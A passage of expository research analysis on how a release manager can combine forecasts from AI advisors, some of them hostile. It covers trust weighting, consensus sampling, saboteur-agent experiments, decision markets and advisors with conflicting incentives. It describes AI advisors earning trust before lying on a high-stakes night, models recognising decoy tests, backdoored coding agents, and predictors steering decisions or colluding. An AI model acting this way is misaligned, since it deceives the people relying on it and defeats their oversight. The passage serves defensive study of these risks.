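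Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. In their model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. They prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If how the mentor decides is simple enough to learn, the rate of questions can fall towards zero. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), aims for total regret that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas WSU's bound on total regret grows without limit. The 2025 paper's algorithm asks the mentor unless the situation is close to one it has already asked about, in which case it acts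 alone. For the release manager, the mentor could be a senior engineer who reviews unfamiliar high-stakes changes. The manager then has to trust that engineer, whom the weights don't cover.

### Limiting the damage on an important night

If the manager can't tell who is hostile, they can still limit what any one advisor can do. With nine honest advisors at 60% and one hostile advisor at 0%, the combined forecast depends on the rule:

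| Rule | Hostile advisor holds 23% | Hostile advisor holds 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 46% | 28% |
| Weighted average, no weight above 20% | 48% | 48% |
| Weighted median | 60% | 0% |
| Unweighted median | 60% | 60% |

A cap of 20% limits one liar to a fifth of the forecast, but three liars could control 60%, so the manager has to assume that few advisors are hostile. A permanent cap also limits the weight of the best advisor. If that advisor's loss is 0.02 a day lower than everyone else's, the cap can add up to 0.016 a day to the manager's loss indefinitely, so the method is no longer no-regret. Applying the cap only to high-stakes changes avoids most of this added loss.

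The weighted median stays within the range of the honest forecasts as long as hostile advisors hold less than half the weight. Above half, they control it, so a hostile advisor can defeat it by building up enough trust. The unweighted median needs a majority of the advisors to be sound, and clones of a hostile advisor can easily outnumber them. Both medians also ignore a lone advisor that has found a real problem. On the manager's first day, when one advisor reported 70% and the change failed, the average forecast was 13% but the median was 5%.

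When advisors disagree sharply, the release manager can abstain from the combined forecast and take the safe option, which here means calling in the payments team whenever two forecasts are more than, say, 20 points apart. This works even if only one sound advisor has noticed the danger. It also lets any hostile advisor cause a false alarm, but an advisor that does this repeatedly loses weight, and the manager can ignore advisors with very little weight. Abstaining suits the release manager because a wasted night on call does far less harm than an outage. It would be a poor rule if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

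Hiding the stakes, by contrast, requires no assumption about how many advisors are sound. If the hostile advisor couldn't tell which of 25 coming failures would be the disaster, it would have to conceal all of them to be sure of concealing that one. Its forecasts would then be no better than reporting 5% every day, and its weight would stay near 10%. But a model that reads the code can tell that a change affects payments. The manager could mix in decoys, such as old high-stakes changes whose outcomes are already known, and score the advisors on those too. This fails if the models recognise the decoys. Højmark and colleagues show a few hand-picked transcripts in which models identified a question as a test and answered accordingly.

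The last day of a contract should also be uncertain, because the sellers in Lei and colleagues' study planned for the end. The study's own remedy was a deposit on each sale. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned a seller $6, compared with $4 for an honest sale of a good product, but a buyer who proved the deception could claim the seller's $8 deposit. With deposits, average counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose. When sellers received messages about a price war, the deposits made little difference to cheating. Like the deposits that deter Sybils, a deposit here works only if the advisor values it more than the outage.

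### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine AI models without using their track records, so patience gains a hostile model nothing. Their method applies to any output, including text, images and decisions. The principal needs to know the probability that each of k models assigns to a given output, and chooses a number s of models that it assumes are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm then works as follows:

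1. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it.
2. It takes the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give this output and divides it by the average of all k probabilities.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to that ratio, and otherwise tries again.
4. After R failed tries, it abstains.

An output to which only one model assigns a high probability has a low ratio, so the algorithm usually rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the principal doesn't have to supply one.

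Suppose three models decide whether the payments team can stay home on the dangerous night. Two sound models say "stay home" with probabilities of 1% and 3%, and a hostile one always says it. Following a randomly chosen model would keep the team home 35% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 4, consensus sampling keeps the team home 3.7% of the time, calls it in 90% of the time and abstains 6% of the time. If two of the three models are hostile, the same settings keep the team home 94% of the time. Setting s to 1 lowers this to about 4%, but the algorithm then abstains the other 96% of the time.

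The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to usually give an answer only if a majority of the models are safe and those safe models overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. Overlap is high when safe models agree on a yes-or-no decision, but it can be tiny for long texts because two safe models rarely write the same page. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The source that hid the numbers was deliberately easy to catch, and with only 30 prompts the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

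For the release manager, the most serious limitation is that the method relies on the safe models being well informed. If they have missed the danger, they too will advise sending the team home, and the method will follow their advice.

### Tests with planted saboteurs

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested track-record weighting on teams of five small language models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Each agent starts with the same credibility score. After every question, GPT-4o mini acts as a judge and gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1. It also estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer. The system then multiplies each agent's credibility by

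1 + η × contribution × r.

A coordinating model receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when agents exchanged messages over randomly chosen links. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the second set covers high-school maths and statistics.

| Agents | GSM8K, no scores | GSM8K, with scores | Maths and statistics, no scores | Maths and statistics, with scores |
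|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 6.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 65.0 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 43.0 |

The scores helped in every case shown, and in all but one of the other combinations that Ebrahimi and colleagues report. They helped much less when the agents couldn't talk to each other, a setup closer to the release manager's sealed forecasts. In that setup, Llama's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.6% on GSM8K and from 35% to 37% on maths and statistics. The scores may help more when agents can talk because saboteurs can then mislead honest agents, which gives the coordinator more errors to correct.

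Track-record weighting can overcome a hostile majority because the judge brings in information from outside the team. The advantage disappears when the judge is weak. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge cut the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Simple majority voting also beat the credibility scores on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the judge's estimates of contribution. They also observed that saboteurs sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which helps a majority vote. WSU would avoid the contribution estimates.

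These saboteurs had instructions to mislead from the first question, so their track records exposed them. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries trained to deceive might be harder to detect. Some systems would make it especially easy for an adversary to earn trust before it starts lying. One version of the trust mechanism in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) sets an agent's trust to the square of its accuracy on ten warm-up questions and never updates it. An adversary that answered all ten correctly would have full trust permanently. Another version updates trust on a random 20% of later questions, so on average it would miss four out of five lies.

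*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of AI agents that wrote code together, in which some members worked normally until a trigger made them send malicious instructions. Other agents reviewed suspicious instructions, and each agent's trust score rose slowly after safe behaviour and fell sharply after unsafe behaviour. The system replaced any agent whose score fell below 0.3. It blocked 92% of attacks on average, compared with 49% for AgentShield, an earlier defence. Without the trust history, it still blocked about 80%.

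Most of the protection therefore came from reading the instructions. The release manager can't do the same with forecasts, because a lie looks just like an honest mistake. The agents also didn't wait long to attack. One in six tasks was malicious, and in a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, trust first dropped clearly at turn 7, but the system didn't remove the agent until turn 69.

Copying the sharp penalty into WSU would weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose an advisor with very little weight believes failure is 60% likely, while all the others report 50%. If it reports 60%, its expected relative loss is −0.01, so it expects to gain weight. If relative losses above zero counted five times as much, the same report would have an expected loss of 0.17, while reporting 50% would have a loss of zero. Honest advisors would then hide their disagreements, which the manager most needs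 to hear about on an important night.

None of these experiments includes an advisor that forecasts accurately for hundreds of rounds and then lies once, when the stakes are high. The release manager could run that test on old incident records by instructing one model to report honestly on 500 past changes and then conceal the failure in the next one. The test would show which of the manager's rules would have triggered a call to the payments team, but not whether any of the ten real advisors plans to do this.

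## When the forecast affects the decision or the outcome

Every scheme so far treats the outcome as unaffected by the reports. That was a reasonable simplification when every change went live regardless and the forecasts determined only how many engineers stayed on call. But people ask for advice to act on it. A 70% forecast of failure may lead the manager to keep more engineers on call, and if they can stop the failure, the forecast has changed the outcome. The manager may also cancel the risky changes, in which case nobody finds out whether they would have failed.

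### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a change has a 20% chance of failing on a normal night. When the combined forecast is above 50%, though, nervous engineers reverse the change at the first odd reading. This happens 95% of the time and is logged as a failure. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would therefore both be accurate. An advisor that can choose between them does better with 95%, because its expected squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 instead of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Under a proper loss, even an accurate forecast is penalized for the uncertainty of the event itself, so an advisor that can influence the event has a reason to make it more certain.

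Comparing the advisors with one another doesn't remove this incentive. If one advisor holds 54% of the weight and reports 95% while the others report 20%, the combined forecast is 60.5% and the engineers reverse the change. The first advisor's expected loss is 0.05 and the others' is 0.61, so the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) rewards the first advisor for a failure it caused.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself changes the risk. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A predictor that minimises its expected squared error reports exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them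 die. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any higher forecast.

The natural remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. The hospital would ask for the patient's risk with extra care and the risk without it, and neither forecast would depend on what it then decides. The release manager could likewise ask for the risk of failure under each set of instructions to the engineers. But the hospital treats each patient only one way, so it can score only one of the two forecasts.

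### Slander that nobody tests

If the predictor honestly reports a risk of 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care and the predictor expects a loss of 0.16. If it instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care. The predictor is then scored only on its honest 90% forecast, for an expected loss of 0.09. Its false claim about the better option is never tested because the hospital doesn't choose that option.

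*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes the same problem for a *decision market*, which runs one prediction market for each option and cancels the markets for the options not taken. For example, a project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The markets stand at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes that B's figure is right but A's should be 70%. If the expert only corrects A's figure, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because it did not improve B's forecast. If the expert also drives B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for correcting A's figure.

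The damage can be larger than hiring the second-best developer. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The last expert to report thinks the market greatly overrates solar. The expert claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, so the company invests in solar, and the expert is then rewarded for correctly predicting that solar would probably lose money.

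### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly better than lying if and only if the principal might choose any of the options, however bad it looks. To see why every option must be possible, suppose the principal never chooses option C, and two advisors disagree only about C. Their beliefs about C don't affect the payment they expect, so they agree on the expected payment for any given report. But for honesty to be strictly better, each advisor would have to expect a higher payment from their own honest report than from the other's, which is impossible if they agree on what both reports would earn.

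If every option has some chance of being chosen, the principal can divide each score by the probability of the option it chose. The score for an option with a 5% chance is then multiplied by 20 when the principal chooses that option. On average, each option contributes 1 times its score (here, 5% × 20 = 1), whatever its probability, so an advisor gains nothing by making one option more likely than another.

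This requires the principal to sometimes do what every advisor advises against. Suppose option B would cause a payments outage with a loss of 1,000 units. Giving B a 1% chance means an expected loss of 10 units each time, ten times the largest possible loss on a routine change. A smaller chance makes outages rarer but payments to advisors larger, and Chen and colleagues showed that the principal's worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. When advisors receive weight instead of money, the step size η has to shrink instead, as it does with rare checks. If an option has a 1% chance, η can be at most 0.005, so bad advisors lose weight about 20 times more slowly than at η = 0.1.

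The advisors also have to believe that the principal would go through with it. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they don't need to know each option's probability of being chosen, but they must trust that it is above zero. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Advisors probably wouldn't, and shouldn't, believe a release manager who promised to cause an outage one time in a hundred.

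There are ways to avoid the lottery in particular settings:

- *Use a stand-in that the principal can observe for every option.* *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of such proxies, so that the score no longer depends on the decision. The release manager could run both options on a test copy of the system and score forecasts of the test results. This works as far as the test resembles the real thing.
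- *Rely on the advisors' own uncertainty.* In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a lender simply lends to the borrowers who look most likely to repay. Honesty can still be strictly best, because an advisor doesn't know when it reports which borrowers will be chosen. A vendor that can predict the other advisors' reports has less of this uncertainty.
- *Ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts.* The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues shows that a principal can get a single expert to recommend the option the principal would most prefer, without any randomness. It works for a broad class of preferences, including those of a principal who wants the highest expected value. The principal has to be able to put its preferences into the payment rule, and it learns little about the options the expert didn't recommend.

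### Paying predictors for the difference between their scores

Hudson removes the incentive to steer the decision by using several predictors, each of which gives a forecast for every option. The principal chooses one option, scores only the forecasts for that option, and pays each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. Choosing an option with a more certain outcome raises all the scores together, so it raises nobody's payment.

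The principal also needs a rule for choosing when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the principal takes the most favourable forecast given for each option, then picks the option that looks best. With at least two predictors, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal picks the option that is actually best. The predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about that option, but may still give false forecasts for the others.

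The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor never expects a negative payment, whichever option the principal takes. Since the payments add up to zero, everyone must expect zero in equilibrium. Suppose one predictor in the intensive care unit claims a 95% risk with extra care. A rival can report the true 20%, and because this forecast is more favourable, the patient gets the extra care. The rival then expects to beat the first predictor by 0.75², or about 0.56, so the false claim can't be part of an equilibrium. Exaggerating an option's merits fails for a similar reason. If the exaggeration gets a poor option chosen, a rival can report the truth about that option without changing the choice, and profit from the difference.

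Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal doesn't have to build its preferences into the scores. WSU already rewards relative performance, and if the manager applies it only to forecasts for the chosen option, the same argument works even when the advisors' weights differ. The argument requires only that gains and losses cancel and that an honest advisor never expects to lose.

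Hudson's model also makes randomising much less dangerous. A principal that wants accurate forecasts for several options can choose at random among only those it would accept if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk the outage.

All of this assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted advisors agree that option A has a 10% risk, but the first puts the risk of option B at 20% and the second at 60%. If both report honestly and the manager averages their forecasts, the manager takes A, which has an average risk of 10% compared with 40% for B. No weight moves because the advisors agree about A. If the first advisor instead claims that A is certain to fail, A's average risk rises to 55% and the manager takes B. The first advisor then expects to outscore the second by 0.16, which at η = 0.1 is worth 0.004 of the total weight. Using the most favourable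 forecast for each option prevents this lie but not the opposite one. The first advisor can report just under 10% for B and still expect to win by about 0.15. An advisor expects to gain most when the manager takes the option on which it thinks its rivals are most wrong. Hudson lists predictors with different information as a problem for future work.

The choice rule is a second difficulty. Averaging works in Hudson's model with two predictors, but not always with three or more. Suppose ten advisors all claim that A has a 95% risk when the truth is 10%, and honestly report 40% for B. If one advisor told the truth about A, A's average would fall only to 86.5%, so the manager would still choose B and the truthful advisor would gain nothing. Judging each option by its most favourable forecast solves this, but it lets a single hostile advisor get any option chosen by reporting that it has no risk.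 That advisor loses weight for the lie, but this doesn't undo the damage if the option brings down the payments system.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models improve their scores by influencing the user's choice, and models trained in the ordinary way learned to do so. They became very accurate about whichever action the user took and less accurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving early. Under the zero-sum payment, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, the zero-sum payment also removed manipulation that models had already learned. When the competitors were two slightly different predictions from the same model, the payment did this faster and more thoroughly than taking away the opportunity to manipulate. Nobody has yet shown these results in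 a realistic setting.

The competitors in these experiments had no way to make a deal. Because the payments always add up to zero, they offer no protection if all the predictors collude. Each predictor gets zero whether they all tell the same lie or are all honest, so even a slight shared interest in the decision is enough reason to lie. The only deterrent is that a member could profit by breaking the agreement, but copies of one model may have no reason to do so. One advisor outside the group makes the lie costly again if the manager takes the most favourable forecast. If the manager averages ten forecasts, however, a lone outsider may be unable to change the decision.

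### Advisors that care about the decision

The predictors in these models want only a good score. A vendor may also care what the manager decides, for instance because it sells one of the two databases the manager is choosing between. That interest could outweigh the payment for a good score.

Suppose an advisor would pay G to move the combined forecast all the way from 0% to 100%, and U to hold all the weight. If its weight is π and it shades its report by e, it moves the combined forecast by π × e, which is worth G × π × e. By the earlier formula it also expects to lose η × π × (1 − π) × e² in weight. As the cost grows with the square of the lie, a small enough lie always pays. The most profitable one is

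e = G / (2 × U × η × (1 − π)).

When the step size η is 0.1, an advisor with a weight of 0.1 shades its report by five percentage points if G is only 0.9% of U. If G is 18% of U, the advisor shades its report all the way to the end of the scale. An advisor shades its report more if its weight is larger or the step size is smaller.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, proved that no payment scheme escapes this. Their example is a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the scientists have ties to construction firms, and others own land that the barriers would devalue. Unless the city ignores the scientists, no finite budget guarantees that it will spend what their true beliefs would justify. When spending rises steadily with the average forecast, the unavoidable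 distortion is roughly proportional to

(total outside interest / payment budget) × (slope² / number of advisors),

where the slope measures how strongly spending responds to the forecast. Wüthrich and colleagues came close to this limit with a scheme that concentrates the payments where a small change in a report would change the decision most. Adding advisors helps even if the total budget stays the same, because each one then has less influence.

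An all-or-nothing decision is harder to protect. If the manager calls in the payments team whenever the combined forecast is above 30%, and honest reports would put it a distance g above that line, an advisor has to shade its report by g/π to prevent the call. It expects to lose

η × (1 − π) × g² / π

in weight. The payment outbids the advisor's interest only if this loss is worth more to it than the decision. At η = 0.1, an advisor with a weight of 0.1 expects to lose 0.00225 when the gap is five points, but only 0.00009 when it is one point. For an advisor with half the weight, the five-point lie costs just 0.00025. Sometimes the advisor simply lacks the influence. With a weight of 0.1, it can't lower a 60% combined forecast by more than 10 points, so no lie of its own would keep the team at home. Near the line, though, almost any interest is enough, and Wüthrich and colleagues proved that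 no budget can fix this for a decision that jumps.

They found a solution for cases where the scientists' interest in the decision comes from a bribe. In their model, a construction firm offers scientists a payment for every dollar the city spends. The firm therefore pays even for spending that would have happened anyway, while a small bribe changes the forecasts only slightly. If the accuracy payments are large enough, no bribe is worth its cost to the firm, and every scientist reports honestly. If the city spends between $30 million and $130 million and the firm keeps 5% of that as profit, a total budget for accuracy payments of $100 million is enough with one scientist, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100.

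Those figures look better than the ones from their lending simulation, which used data on small loans to 75 farmers in Uganda. When a briber's stake was as large as the loan, the lender needed about 100,000 advisors to profit from their advice. The release manager has only ten advisors, and a vendor that owns its model can influence it without paying a bribe.

### Advisors with opposing aims

A principal could set the advisors' interests against one another instead of outbidding them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's aim includes the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every sale one company gains is lost by another, the biases cancel out, and the average of the models' aims is exactly the doctor's aim.

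The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' aims is close to the user's. Each aim assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of action and circumstances, and the weighted average, plus a constant if necessary, must be within ε of the user's number for every combination. The user doesn't have to know the weights, and no advisor needs to be well aligned on its own.

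Each AI company first commits to how its model will answer. The user learns these policies, consults the models and acts on what she hears. Collina and colleagues proved three results about the equilibria among the companies:

1. If a perfectly aligned advisor could show the user her best action, she does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned ones than with the aligned one.
2. If an aligned advisor could only give her good estimates of each action's value, she still does nearly as well as possible, provided that she states her beliefs openly and chooses with some randomness. What she knows and what the advisors know must also overlap in a certain way.
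3. If she tests all the advisors and then uses only the best one, the 2ε limit holds without any assumption about who knows what.

The first proof is short. Any company could switch to the policy of a perfectly aligned advisor, but in equilibrium none of them would gain by switching. The average of the companies' aims, using the weights from the condition, is close to the user's aim. Averaging the companies' gains from switching with the same weights therefore shows that she wouldn't gain much from the switch either. In the third result, a company that switched would win the user's business outright, so if she were being badly served, at least one company would want to switch.

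The second result is much weaker in practice because its error terms shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions and a 10% allowance for conversations that fail to converge, one of these terms falls to 0.1 only after about 60 trillion rounds.

Advisors with opposing aims can still mislead a decision-maker if they don't respond to one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge's aim is the sum of the lawyers' aims. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence calls all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge then acquits half of the guilty, even though either lawyer could have revealed the truth.

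The experiments mostly test whether the condition is plausible. Collina and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 reworded versions of a prompt and had it judge 1,000 moral scenarios. Measured against the answers to the original prompt, the best weighted average of these "advisors" had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. On film ratings, measured against real viewers' averages, the reduction was over 70%, but a plain average did worse than the best single advisor. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model. These results measure average error, but the theorems require the gap to be small for every relevant action and circumstance. In small simulations of the third result, with up to six advisors, the user never did worse than the theorem allows, and adding a second advisor usually helped her a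 lot.

Whether the aims cancel depends on the question. They might when the release manager is choosing between products that the advisors' vendors sell. They probably won't when the question is whether AI-written changes can skip human review, because every vendor may profit if the answer is yes, and no weighting removes a bias that all the advisors share. Collina and colleagues also consider models whose goals differ from the user's only by independent, random errors. By their formula, guaranteeing an ε of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 models when there are two actions and two possible circumstances. Ten models guarantee only about 0.5, which makes the 2ε limit meaningless. Models built by similar methods may also have correlated errors.

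Weighting advisors by track record works whatever their aims, as long as outcomes arrive often, mistakes are tolerable and past accuracy is a guide to the next forecast. The manager's routine changes meet these conditions. Opposing aims could help where the record is weakest, on a rare decision with high stakes or one whose outcome nobody will see, because the argument for using them depends on each advisor's incentives rather than its past accuracy.

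But the theorems assume that the user knows how each model will answer in every situation, including rare ones. Collina and colleagues suggest that she learns this from which product she is using and how it has answered in the past. This is again a track record, and a model that lies only in rare situations will have a good one until such a situation arises.
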